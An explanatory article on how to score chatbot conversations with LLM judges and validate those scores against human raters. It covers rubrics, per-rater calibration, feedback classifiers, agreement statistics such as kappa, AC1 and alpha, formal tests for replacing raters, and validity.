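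A prompted judge receives the transcript, a question and the permitted answers. Because it is a language model, it assigns a probability to each answer, and these probabilities carry more information than the single answer it would output. Suppose a shop asks how satisfied the customer would be overall, from 1 to 4, and the judge gives the four ratings probabilities of 5, 10, 35 and 50 percent. The most likely rating is 4, but the average weighted by probability is 3.3, which also reflects the chance the judge gave to lower ratings.

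The shop could instead train a smaller model on ratings it has already collected. That makes each score cheaper but requires a lot of labelled data. Wang and colleagues trained two small language models to predict users' ratings, and the correlations were below 0.04. On the Copilot data, Lin and colleagues found that SPUR did best when there were few labelled conversations, but that a regression using both SPUR's item scores and text embeddings did better when there were more.

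Prompting a large model with twenty criteria for each of several million conversations is expensive. Lin and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 label a set of conversations for gratitude and for negative feedback, and trained two cheap classifiers to reproduce its labels. The classifiers also copy whatever mistakes GPT-4 made.

### Combining the criteria and calibrating to people

SPUR adds up its item scores, and the judge decides how much each item matters. Kim and colleagues instead estimate the weights from data. A language model proposes a criterion, such as "User thanks for alternative suggestion", and writes five messages that would fit it. A program measures how closely each real message resembles those examples. The method keeps the criterion if it improves predictions on messages set aside for testing, and a regression sets its weight. Once the weights are fixed, scoring a new message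 no longer requires a large language model.

A single set of weights still assumes that everyone judges alike, so *LLM-RUBRIC* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) predicts each human rater's judgments separately. It used nine questions about conversations in which a chatbot helps with Microsoft's cloud software. Eight covered specific matters such as naturalness, the presence and suitability of citations, conciseness and efficiency. The ninth was how satisfied the user would be overall, from 1 to 4. The judge, GPT-3.5, answered each question in a separate prompt so that one answer couldn't influence another.

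The judge's probabilities for all nine questions form a list x, which goes into a small neural network. Its first layer computes

z = σ((W + Wᵃ) · [1; x])

W holds weights that apply to every rater, and Wᵃ holds adjustments for rater a. The function σ keeps the results within a fixed range, and the 1 lets the network add a constant. A second layer works the same way. The network outputs the probability that rater a would give each possible answer to each question, and the predicted rating is the average of the answers weighted by these probabilities, as in the shop's 3.3.

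Hashemi and colleagues trained the network on 741 ratings that 24 professional annotators gave to 250 conversations between chatbots and simulated users. They trained it first to predict the answers to all nine questions, then mainly to predict overall satisfaction.

For the kettle conversation, the shop would replace the questions about citations with its own. Suppose one of its raters dislikes seeing customers repeat themselves and gives the conversation a 2. The judge's 3.3 for overall satisfaction is far from that, but its answers on efficiency lean low, and the network has learned that this rater's overall ratings drop when those answers do. The network might predict probabilities of 15, 50, 30 and 5 percent for ratings of 1 to 4, which gives an expected rating of 2.25. If it predicts 3.1 and 3.4 for two other raters, the shop can average the three and report 2.9. Hashemi and colleagues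 suggest averaging the predictions for trusted raters for monitoring, though a lawyer searching for relevant documents might prefer the highest prediction.

The test used 223 real conversations between the chatbots and 13 of the annotators, who then rated their own conversations. The table gives the root-mean-square error on the scale from 1 to 4, a measure of typical error that gives more weight to large errors.

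| How the rating was predicted | Error |
|---|---|
| The judge's most likely answer on overall satisfaction | 1.19 |
| The judge's expected answer on overall satisfaction | 0.90 |
| The same number for every conversation | 0.82 |
| The judge's answer on overall satisfaction, adjusted to each rater | 0.78 |
| All nine questions, adjusted to each rater | 0.42 |

Asking the judge directly how satisfied the user would be produced a larger error than always predicting the average. Learning adjustments for individual raters barely helped when the judge answered only that question. Adding the other eight questions cut the error to roughly half that of always predicting the average. Without the adjustments for individual raters, the error rose to 0.60.

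The size of the improvement is uncertain because the reported figures are hard to reconcile. Hashemi and colleagues report that the full model explains about three quarters of the variance in ratings. In a single pool of ratings, that implies a correlation of about 0.87 between predictions and ratings, but they report 0.35. The full model beats the alternatives on both measures, so the finding that it ranks first is more reliable than the claim that it halves the error. GPT-3.5 is also outdated, and a current judge might do better when asked directly.

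Much of the remaining error came from the judge's answers, not from how the network combined them. When Hashemi and colleagues gave the network the raters' own answers to the eight specific questions, the correlation with overall satisfaction rose to 0.72. On its own, GPT-3.5 rated redundancy, conciseness and efficiency very poorly, with correlations below 0.06.

A team without a trained network can still correct for generous or strict raters. Suppose a judge gives the three kettle replies 3, 4 and 5, an average of 4, and the man's past ratings average 3.2. One method that Wang and colleagues tested shifts every score by the difference, −0.8, and rounds to get 2, 3 and 4, which are the ratings he gave.

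The other method keeps only the order of the judge's scores and replaces the scores with values drawn from the customer's past ratings. If his past ratings were 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 and 5, the three replies get 1, 3 and 5, because he has tended to use the extremes. In a comparison on 20 users, both methods raised agreement with users' ratings by about the same amount, from 0.28 to 0.34 on a weighted kappa, which penalises large misses more than small ones.

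Both corrections tie the customer's new scores to his old ones. If the shop's chatbot improves and he has better conversations, either correction will pull his scores back to where they were. To compare models, Wang and colleagues use a variant that keeps the differences between them.

### Reading the user's next message

The shop could skip the rubric and infer the quality of each reply from what the customer wrote next. OpenAI's classifier of ChatGPT conversations works this way. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) uses more detailed categories from earlier research. A message can contain praise, no feedback, or one of four kinds of negative feedback: the user rephrases the request, says the reply was wrong without explaining how to fix it, says it was wrong and explains how to fix it, or asks for missing information.

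The first reply scores badly because the man's response, "I don't want to return it, I just need a lid", is a complaint with a correction. The third scores well because he responds "Great, thanks". The second is harder to score. The man says that Thursday doesn't suit him, which sounds negative, but the chatbot had no information about his trip. One classifier might label his message a correction, another a sign of engagement, and a third neutral.

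These differences have large effects in real data. WildChat is a collection of conversations that people agreed to share in return for free access to ChatGPT. Liu and colleagues read 34 of them closely and found feedback in the second message of 30. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from the same collection and found explicit feedback in only 18 percent. Liu and colleagues would count a request to label the y-axis of a plot as feedback, because it implies that the plot was incomplete. A stricter classifier could pass over the request because it contains no explicit opinion.

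How a company treats neutral messages matters even more. In the sample that Peng and colleagues analysed, about 82 percent of follow-up messages were neutral, 17 percent negative and 1 percent positive. If a company drops the neutral messages, about 6 percent of the rest are positive. If it counts them as positive, the share rises to 83 percent of all messages. If it scores the messages −1, 0 and 1 and averages them, the result is −0.16.

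If the man had closed the window without writing "Great, thanks", the reply that solved his problem would have no score. The record would contain only one complaint and one ambiguous message.

There is good evidence that the tone of a user's next message is informative. In the Google study of software developers, Nam and colleagues found 32 turns that had both a thumbs rating and a next message with a clear tone, and the rating and the tone were significantly associated. Conversations with a negative tone lasted about ten turns, compared with six for positive and four for neutral ones, which fits the idea that people complain when they are stuck. The method was better at recognising displeasure than pleasure, matching human labels for 85 percent of the messages it called negative and 69 percent of those it called positive.

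Some of the noise comes from the classifier. Developers often paste error messages into the chat, and the Google classifier mislabelled many of these as anger, so Nam and colleagues had to add a second step that separated the developer's own words from the pasted text. In the conversations that Liu and colleagues labelled in full, GPT-4o-mini found only 36 percent of the messages that contained feedback, and 39 percent of the messages it flagged contained none.

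Better classifiers won't remove the noise that comes from users. Liu and colleagues found that the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because people praised the model for answering requests it should have refused. Lin and colleagues ran their gratitude and complaint classifiers on a week of Copilot traffic and found that people gave more of their positive feedback through the thumbs buttons and more of their negative feedback in words. A company that counts only thumbs will therefore see more positive feedback than one that counts only messages.

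Peng and colleagues found a way to score replies that have no next message. They sorted 186,000 replies from WildChat by the user's reaction, from explicit rejection (1) through error correction (2) and positive engagement (3) to explicit satisfaction (4), and left out those whose reactions stayed neutral. They then trained a reward model to predict the level from the conversation up to and including the reply. It estimates the probability that the level exceeds 1, 2 and 3, and adds them up:

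R = 1 + P(level > 1) + P(level > 2) + P(level > 3)

For the chatbot's offer of a new kettle, the probabilities might be 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, which gives a score of 2.6. The shop could score the last reply the same way even if the man had left without replying, but the score would be a guess based on how other people reacted to other replies.

Users often react angrily when a chatbot rightly refuses a request, so Peng and colleagues had a language model find 572 such cases in the training data and fix their labels. With this correction, a smaller version of the reward model preferred a proper refusal to a harmful answer in 90 percent of tests, compared with 28.5 percent without it. But the correction also made the model less likely to prefer the helpful answer to harmless requests, which it did in 72 percent of tests, down from 97 percent.

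## Agreement between automated scores and human raters

How closely an automated judge appears to agree with human raters depends heavily on the choice of statistic and raters. The same ratings can produce 92 percent agreement and a kappa of 0.29, and a judge that agrees well with one group of people may hardly agree with another.

### Percent agreement, kappa and AC1

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same rating. It is easy to understand, but it can be high simply because one rating is much more common than the others. If a human calls 94 of 100 conversations good, an automated judge that labels everything "good" will agree with the human 94 percent of the time.

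Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, pₑ:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Multiplying the two raters' shares for each label and adding the products gives pₑ, the agreement expected by chance. A kappa below 0 means the raters agreed less often than they would by chance.

Suppose a human and a judge label two samples of 100 conversations, one mostly good and one evenly split.

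| | Mostly good sample | Balanced sample |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "good" | 90 | 46 |
| Both say "bad" | 2 | 46 |
| Only the human says "bad" | 4 | 4 |
| Only the judge says "bad" | 4 | 4 |
| Percent agreement | 92 | 92 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 88.7 | 50 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

In the mostly good sample, each rater labels 94 of the 100 conversations good, so chance agreement is 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06, or 0.887. Kappa is then (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or 0.29. This low figure reflects a real weakness in the judge, which found only two of the six conversations the human labeled bad. In the balanced sample, it found 46 of 50.

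Kappa can also change with the share of bad conversations in the sample, even if the judge's accuracy on good and bad conversations stays the same. A judge that correctly labels 92 percent of good conversations and 92 percent of bad ones has a kappa of 0.84 if half the conversations are bad, but 0.54 if only 6 percent are. A developer who tests a judge on a sample with extra bad conversations can therefore expect a lower kappa on ordinary traffic.

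*A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (Tan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) provides an extreme case. A language model wrote conversations, each of which was meant to include a particular clinical recommendation, and clinicians scored each conversation 0, 0.5 or 1 on whether the recommendation was there. Two groups of clinicians gave identical scores 97.05 percent of the time, yet kappa was −0.01, because nearly every score was 1 and chance alone would have produced about 97 percent agreement.

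These figures measure agreement between people only, with no automated judge involved. They support the claim that nearly all the conversations were suitable, but they don't show that clinicians could reliably spot an unsuitable one. The two groups agreed on which conversations were unsuitable no more often than chance would predict.

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed the AC1 coefficient for such cases. It has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With two labels, the estimate is pₑ = 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of items that the raters call "good". This estimate is small when one label dominates. Gwet's reasoning is that raters seldom guess when most items are easy. AC1 is 0.91 for the mostly good sample and would be about 0.97 for the clinicians.

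AC1 can be high even for a judge that misses every bad conversation. A judge that labelled everything in the mostly good sample "good" would have a kappa of 0 but an AC1 of 0.94, higher than that of the judge that found two of the bad conversations. AC1 is useful for checking whether raters apply an easy criterion consistently, but it is a poor test of a judge meant to find rare failures. A developer learns more about such a judge from the share of bad conversations it catches and the share of good ones it wrongly flags.

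When labels are reasonably balanced, the choice between kappa and AC1 makes little difference. *MSI-Bench* (Xiong, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a test of voice assistants in group conversations, compared an automated judge's pass-or-fail decisions with those of human raters. The judge and the raters each passed about 60 percent of items, and kappa was 0.63 and AC1 was 0.67.

### Graded ratings, several raters and rankings

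Plain kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa avoids this, usually by squaring the differences:

κ_w = 1 − (average observed penalty) / (average penalty expected by chance)

If a human rates four replies 1, 2, 4 and 5, and a judge rates them 2, 1, 5 and 4, no ratings match and plain kappa is −0.33. Weighted kappa can instead penalize each disagreement by the square of its size. Every rating here is off by one point, so the average penalty is 1. Pairing the ratings at random would give an average penalty of 5, so weighted kappa is 1 − 1/5, or 0.80. This measure suits ordered ratings if one-point errors do little harm. If a company acts on every reply rated below 3, small errors near that threshold matter more than their penalties reflect.

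Krippendorff's alpha extends the same idea to any number of raters, including cases where each person rates only some of the items:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole pool. Researchers can define disagreement as a mismatch for labels or as a distance for ordered ratings. Alpha is the natural choice when many raters share the work. For the two samples in the table, alpha is 0.29 and 0.84, the same as kappa, so it has the same problem with lopsided labels.

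Rank correlation measures whether two raters put items in the same order. Spearman's version, when no items are tied, is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between an item's two ranks and n is the number of items. In the example with four replies, every rank is off by one, so ρ is 1 − 24/60, or 0.6. Rank correlation fits a score that developers use to order chatbots or replies. Like Pearson's correlation, the ordinary kind, it ignores a judge's constant generosity, so neither is enough if a company wants to publish the average rating.

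### Single items and averages

An automated judge can agree only moderately with human raters on single items but closely on total scores, because random errors partly cancel when the item scores are added. *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (Globerson, Keeling and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Google, tested this on news segments that high-school students designed from a short story. Trained experts and a judge both scored each part of a submission from 0 to 2. The researchers used 100 submissions to refine the prompt and rubrics, and kept another 180 for the test. Kappa was 0.66 on single parts, while the correlation between total scores was 0.88.

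The total matters for a student's overall grade, but the lower figure applies to any feedback on each part. A correlation of 0.88 also doesn't rule out a judge that gives everyone a few points too many, because correlation doesn't measure how generous the scores are.

Judges can also agree about how ratings differ between conditions while disagreeing about the ratings themselves. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique, 2026), AI assistants booked hotels and restaurants for simulated users with assigned personalities. Two judges rated from 1 to 5 how well each assistant adapted to its user. Their scores correlated at only 0.15, partly because one gave the lowest rating unless the adaptation was explicit, while the other gave credit for a calm, organised manner. But they agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.92, about which personality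 traits showed the largest rise in ratings when the assistant was told the user's trait. The researchers sensibly draw conclusions only from these differences in ratings.

Judges that agree well with people about average quality don't necessarily have trouble with the same items. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) compared 17 judges with eight human raters on 1,600 news summaries from SummEval, a standard test set. They fitted a statistical model that separates a summary's quality from the strictness of each rater and criterion. The humans' and judges' quality estimates correlated at 0.37. They then measured how far each summary's ratings differed from the statistical model's predictions, as a sign that the summary was hard to rate. The rank correlation between humans and judges on this measure was 0.09.

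Keeping only the three expert raters and the seven larger judges raised the correlation for quality to 0.69 but left the one for difficulty at 0.09. Judges' ratings were more erratic on a summary's factual consistency with its source, while people's were more erratic on its coherence. A company that sends conversations to human reviewers only when several judges disagree may therefore miss many that people would disagree on.

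### The ceiling set by human disagreement

Nobody has an answer key for how satisfying or tactful a conversation was. Human raters make mistakes and disagree with each other, so even a perfect judge wouldn't always match their ratings.

Suppose half of a set of conversations are good, and two people each label 80 percent of them correctly, making errors independently. They will agree with each other on 68 percent (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), a kappa of 0.36. An automated judge that never makes a mistake will agree with either person on 80 percent, a kappa of 0.60, so a developer who expects a perfect judge to score near 1 would reject it.

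For correlations, the ceiling is the square root of the reliability of the human ratings. If one person's ratings have a reliability of R, the average of k people's ratings has a reliability of

Rₖ = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

If a single rater's reliability (R) is 0.45, the average of three raters has a reliability of 0.71, and the ceiling on a judge's correlation with that average is 0.84. Adding raters raises the ceiling, so a judge usually agrees more with an average of several people than with any one of them. Comparing the judge's agreement with a human average to the agreement between two individual people therefore overstates how well the judge performs relative to a person.

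Many studies argue that a judge can replace a human rater if it agrees with people as well as they agree with one another. This is partly reasonable, since a judge that was right 80 percent of the time in the example, with independent errors, would match the human kappa of 0.36. But the standard becomes easier to meet as the human raters get worse. If each person labels only 60 percent of conversations correctly, their kappa with each other is 0.04. A judge that mislabels 30 percent of conversations would still have a kappa of 0.08 with each of them, twice the human figure.

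Shared mistakes can also raise agreement. If human raters and the automated judge both overrate confident replies, they will agree more often without being more accurate.

In the booking study, Shoaeinaeini and colleagues recruited people online to compare 175 pairs of dialogues. Two people rated each pair, choosing which assistant the user would have found more satisfying or answering "About the same". They gave the same answer for 47.4 percent of pairs, with a kappa of 0.189. On average, the two automated judges agreed with people 59.0 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.337.

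Ties explain part of the disagreement. People answered "About the same" in 22 percent of ratings, while one judge did so for 0.6 percent of pairs and the other for 7.4 percent. With ties removed, kappa rose to 0.525 between judges and people and to 0.304 between people. These figures measure something narrower, because they leave out the pairs on which a person saw no clear winner. A judge that almost never reports a tie will pick winners where people see none, which matters if a company wants to know whether a new version is noticeably better.

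Shoaeinaeini and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable substitutes for human observers. The evidence suggests that the judges captured what the two observers had in common, since the observers agreed with each other and disagreed with a judge on only seven or eight of the 175 pairs. But the observers gave the same answer on only 83 pairs, so most pairs had no shared human answer to compare with the judges' answers. The users were also simulated, so nobody could check whether the judges or the observers were right about satisfaction.

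The Google study had more careful raters and a more demanding task. Its 188 participants worked with AI teammates on group assignments, and two education experts from New York University rated how well each participant resolved conflicts and managed the project. The experts scored each skill from 1 to 4 or marked that there was too little evidence to judge. Even after several rounds of practice with the rubric, their agreement with each other ranged from a kappa of 0.45 to 0.64. Globerson and colleagues report that the automated judge agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

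This is better evidence for the judge because the human raters agreed with each other more, but it relies on only two experts. The judge rated each message 20 times, and a regression trained on the experts' ratings converted the results into a score for the conversation. The researchers tested the regression on conversations it hadn't been trained on, but the same two experts had rated those too. The result shows that software can learn to rate as these two people do. Experts from another school of thought might agree less with its scores.

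In the voice-assistant study, the judge agreed with annotators (kappa 0.63) slightly more than the annotators agreed with one another (0.56). Xiong and colleagues describe the judge as statistically indistinguishable from an additional annotator. But the annotators saw the judge's written evidence before giving their own verdicts, which could have drawn them towards its conclusions and made the comparison unfair.

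LLM judges sometimes agree with one another much more than human raters do. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had three law students and three LLM judges, each from a different company, rate a model's analyses of free-speech cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Agreement on the analyses' thoroughness (alpha) was 0.41 among the LLM judges and 0.09 among the students. The LLM judges' rank correlations with the average student rating were only 0.16 to 0.33. The researchers conclude that the LLM judges are consistent but not a valid substitute for people.

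The agreement among judges shouldn't count as three independent confirmations, since models from different companies can share habits. There is less reason to conclude that the judges are wrong. If the students' alpha of 0.09 is a rough guide to one student's reliability, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.23, and even a perfect judge's correlation with that average could reach only about 0.48. Given that maximum, 0.33 is respectable. The students' ratings clustered near the top of the scale, which lowers alpha, and with ratings like these nobody can tell a judge's errors from human noise. However, all six raters ranked the three prompting methods in the same order for thoroughness.

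### Tests for replacing a rater

A formal test can set a clearer standard than comparing two kappas. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes one that needs at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 items. The test sets aside one rater at a time and compares how well that person and the LLM judge match the remaining raters.

Suppose three people rate a reply 4, 4 and 2, and the judge rates it 4. If the third person is set aside, the judge matches both remaining ratings and the third person matches neither, so the item counts in the judge's favour. If the first person is set aside instead, the judge and that person each match one of the two remaining ratings, so the item counts in favour of both.

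Repeating this over all items gives two proportions for each person: how often the judge did at least as well as the person, and how often the person did at least as well as the judge. The judge beats that person if

(judge's proportion) > (person's proportion) − ε

by a statistically significant margin. The allowance ε reflects how much cheaper the judge is. After a correction for running several tests, the judge passes if it beats at least half the raters.

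The allowance can decide the result. Suppose that over 100 items the judge does at least as well as one rater on 80, and the rater does at least as well as the judge on 85, with 65 ties counting for both. The judge is slightly worse, but it wins comfortably with the allowance of 0.2 that Calderon and colleagues use for experts. It doesn't win with the 0.1 they use for crowdworkers. Experts cost more, so the allowance is larger when the judge is compared with them, even though developers often hire experts because mistakes would have serious consequences.

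Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, with widely varying results. With simple prompts, no model passed on MT-Bench's comparisons of chatbot conversations, although Zheng and colleagues had reported 85 percent agreement between GPT-4 and people on that test set. On ratings of emotional support for queer teenagers, every model passed for sensitivity, but on four of the ten criteria, no model did. A judge's success on one criterion is therefore weak evidence that it will succeed on another. These models are now outdated, but newer ones still need testing.

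*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduced a successor for large projects in which different people rate different items. A computer repeatedly draws a sample of items and three human ratings for each, then replaces one of the three with the judge's rating and recalculates alpha. The judge passes if alpha reliably falls by less than a tenth of the human disagreement, which is 1 minus alpha. If the human ratings have an alpha of 0.40, for example, the drop must be less than 0.06.

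The researchers ran this test on 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35 percent) with a standard prompt, and in 95 (47 percent) with each model's best prompting method. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets. The researchers could check the test itself on one image dataset that came with known correct answers. There, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average human passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

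The test is unreliable when people barely agree, because their ratings are then close to random and replacing one with another random rating changes little. In simulations, a judge that guessed could pass when human alpha was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets on preferences between AI-generated outputs fell below that level, and the law students' ratings of thoroughness would too. The booking study had only two raters for each pair, which is too few for either test.

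Passing also depends largely on agreeing with the majority of raters. In simulations where a larger and a smaller group of raters held different views, a judge that followed the larger group usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely did. A developer who wants a judge to reflect both groups can run the test separately with each group's ratings.

### Items with more than one defensible rating

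Careful readers could reasonably label many conversations in different ways, including the kettle customer's question about delivery. All the methods above, however, treat disagreement between two ratings as a sign that at least one is wrong. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) show in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that such conversations can change which judge a developer selects and what the developer concludes about the system being judged.

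In an invented example, 60 of 100 conversations have one correct label, and the other 40 could reasonably be labeled "satisfied" or "neutral". Human raters, forced to choose one label, get all the clear cases right and choose "satisfied" in 36 of the 40 ambiguous ones. Judge A also gets every clear case right but labels every ambiguous one "neutral". Judge B gets ten clear cases wrong and labels every ambiguous one "satisfied".

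Judge A agrees with the human labels on 64 of 100 conversations and judge B on 86, so a developer would choose B. But if raters could mark every label they found defensible, A would be right on all 100 and B on only 90. Percent agreement counts harmless differences in taste as errors, so it ranks A below B even though only B made real errors.

Guerdan and colleagues treat three choices as parts of a single design: how raters give their answers, how researchers combine those answers, and which measure of agreement they use. Letting raters choose several labels takes more of their time, but it is worthwhile when a pilot shows that they often hesitate between two.

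Dropping the doubtful items takes less work but is misleading. In the medical benchmark, the judge could only answer 0 or 1, while human raters could also give 0.5. Tan and colleagues report judge-human kappas of 0.84 for whether a model had recognised a recommendation and 0.70 for whether it had followed one. Both figures leave out every item that a human rated 0.5 (about 41 percent of items in the first task and 44 percent in the second). The judge performed well on clear cases, but the kappas don't measure its performance on the rest.

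### Agreement with whom?

Even a reliable group of raters may be the wrong group to compare a judge with. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) uses 1,600 SummEval summaries that both three experts and five crowdworkers had rated. One judge's scores had a correlation of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average, depending on the criterion, and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers' average.

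Each crowdworker's ratings correlated with the average of the other four at about 0.62, so the crowdworkers weren't rating at random. Across six judge models of increasing size, the average correlation with experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but the correlation with crowdworkers never exceeded 0.06, so a weak judge doesn't explain the disagreement with crowdworkers. The experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did.

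The two groups seem to have responded to different things. The crowdworkers' ratings varied with the news article being summarized but hardly at all with the system that wrote the summary, while the experts' ratings varied substantially with the system. Although the crowdworkers' ratings were consistent, they were almost useless for finding out which system writes better summaries.

This doesn't prove that the experts were right, and Narayanan doesn't claim that it does. The experts also rated in two rounds and saw one another's first scores before the second. Their alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71. The crowdworkers, who rated once and separately, had an alpha of 0.49, so they were more consistent than the experts were in the first round. The study covers one set of news summaries and one family of judges, so the gap may be smaller for conversations. It is still a strong reason to distrust any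 claim that a judge "agrees with humans" if the kind of rater isn't specified.

It may also explain part of what Cong and colleagues found, because their main analysis pooled the experts and crowdworkers. When they dropped the crowdworkers and the smaller judges, agreement about quality rose sharply.

### What a validation report should state

A sound report first describes the raters, including how many there were, what they knew about the subject, how they were trained, and whether they could see one another's ratings or the automated judge's. It also states whether the raters were the users or outsiders estimating what users felt.

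The report then gives the number of items and how many had more than one rater. In the Google study of teamwork, about a quarter of the 373 conversations had two expert ratings, so the estimate of human agreement is based on fewer than 100 conversations. The report should also list exclusions, especially ties and borderline ratings, and state whether the same items were used to tune the judge.

Readers also need to know how the researchers chose the items, because some statistics depend more on the sample than on the judge. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had a judge use checklists to mark short science answers whose correct marks were known. A common measure of internal consistency was 0.522 for the judge's marks and 0.523 for the correct ones, even though the judge had made mistakes. In simulations with the same error rate, the measure ranged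 from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers varied in quality. A team that reports such a measure should also report how much its items vary in quality.

Every figure needs a confidence interval, which should account for related items, such as several conversations with the same user. In the mostly good sample of 100, the 95 percent interval for percent agreement runs from about 85 to 96. The judge found two of the six bad conversations, and the interval for that detection rate runs from about 10 to 70 percent. A random sample that seems large can contain too few failures to show whether a judge detects them. The team can add conversations that are likely to be bad, as long as it says so and adjusts for them when estimating rates in ordinary traffic.

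The report should break the results down by topic, language, type of request or rubric item, and give separate rates for wrong passes and wrong fails. Zhu's judge made mistakes on 4.7 percent of its marks, and nearly all of them were lenient. It accepted 10.4 percent of the points that were missing from an answer but rejected only 0.1 percent of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so rewriting those five would be the obvious first step.

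## Validity: whether a score measures what it claims to

A good validation report can establish that a judge agrees with people. Companies usually want to conclude something stronger, that the judge measures quality. The argument for that has three premises:

1. The judge's ratings agree closely with those of human raters.
2. The human raters mostly get quality right.
3. The judge and the raters agree because both respond to quality.

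Agreement statistics test only the first premise. The third fails when the judge and the raters share a mistake, and it can fail while the other two are true. Suppose people compare 100 pairs of answers. In 70 pairs the better answer is also the longer one, and the raters always choose it. In the other 30 the better answer is shorter, but length misleads the raters into choosing the longer one in 20 of them. A program that always picks the longer answer ignores the content but agrees with the raters on 90 pairs, while a perfect judge agrees with them only on the 80 they got right.

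Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, looked for this problem in public test sets that developers use to check judges. They trained simple programs to predict the preferred answer from surface features such as length, punctuation and short strings of letters. On MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' set of chatbot comparisons, the programs matched human votes on 67.4 percent of pairs, where chance would give 50. Longer answers are sometimes better and strings of letters carry some meaning, so this doesn't prove that the voters were mistaken. But a judge that agrees with those votes 70 percent of the time does only 2.6 percentage points better than these programs, which can't follow an argument.

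Removing one surface cue can create another. RewardBench, a test set for reward models, was designed to keep preferred answers from being longer than rejected ones. As a result, always picking the shorter answer is right on 59.7 percent of pairs. Surface cues helped least on RM-Bench, which includes every pair in three different styles. The programs that use only such cues got just 54.7 percent of its pairs right, so agreement with its labels is better evidence that a judge responds to content.

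### Three kinds of validity

A score has content validity if its criteria cover all the important parts of the construct. The kettle shop could test this by reading a few hundred complaints about its chatbot and checking whether each one falls under an item in its rubric. If customers keep complaining about wrong delivery dates and no item covers accuracy, the rubric has a gap.

A score has construct validity if it responds only to the quality it is meant to measure. A shop could test its chatbot's score by editing the chatbot's offer of a free replacement kettle. Rewording the offer without changing its meaning should leave the score unchanged, while changing "free" to "half price" should lower it.

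Criterion validity is how well the score predicts an outcome that matters outside the rating process. The shop could check whether customers whose conversations scored highly were less likely to contact it again about the same problem within two weeks.

High agreement with human ratings doesn't guarantee any of these. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of metrics with close agreement but poor content validity. The team built MyScholarQA, a tool that infers a researcher's profile from papers they choose, suggests ways to tailor the answer to their question, and then writes a research report. Their automated metrics checked, among other things, whether the profile contradicted the papers it cited and whether the report followed the chosen suggestions. Most of these metrics agreed with one author's ratings 82 to 97 percent of the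 time.

Then 21 computer science researchers tried the tool in 90-minute interviews. They were satisfied with 73 percent of what they rated, but their complaints about the rest revealed nine common faults that the metrics had missed. For example, a profile could describe one paper correctly but wrongly present something from it as typical of all the person's work. Users also rejected suggestions that would have narrowed the report too much, and found some reports too vague to be useful. The agreement figures did not reflect these faults because they covered only what the team had thought to measure.

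### Changing the wording and changing the substance

Research on judges' faults has mostly tested whether irrelevant changes, such as padding or extra formatting, alter a verdict. Chen and colleagues argue that this is only half of a proper test, because a judge that gives every answer the same verdict would pass it perfectly. They measure two proportions:

invariance = share of wording-only edits after which the verdict stays the same

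sensitivity = share of substantive edits after which the verdict changes

A judge that never changes its verdict has an invariance of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, while one that changes it after any edit has an invariance of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. Both judges are useless, but each would average 0.5, so Chen and colleagues always report both proportions.

They applied the test to the narrow question of whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. One sentence, adapted from their examples, is "The method may improve performance in this basin." Moving "in this basin" to the front changes only the wording, so a judge's verdict should stay the same. The verdict should change if "all basins" replaces "this basin", because the claim then goes further than the evidence.

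If a language model decided which edits were substantive, the test would only show whether judges agree with that model. The researchers therefore had one model write the edits, a model from another family check them, and three human annotators decide whether the new version claimed too much. The annotators weren't told which sentence was the original. This left 246 substantive edits and 96 wording-only edits.

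Across four domains, the seven judges kept their verdicts after an average of about 19 in 20 changes of wording (invariance 0.945), but also after about two thirds of the changes that overstated a claim (sensitivity 0.319).

Invariance was high partly because the researchers chose the cutoff for turning each judge's graded scores into verdicts so that invariance was at least 0.90. A different cutoff could have made a judge more sensitive but less invariant. The main finding is therefore the judges' low sensitivity at this level of invariance.

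Sensitivity also differed greatly between judges, from 9.3 percent for Llama 4 Scout to 56.1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku often gave a different grade when it rated the same item twice, but this noise can explain only a small part of its sensitivity, because Haiku changed its verdict after only 8.3 percent of wording-only edits.

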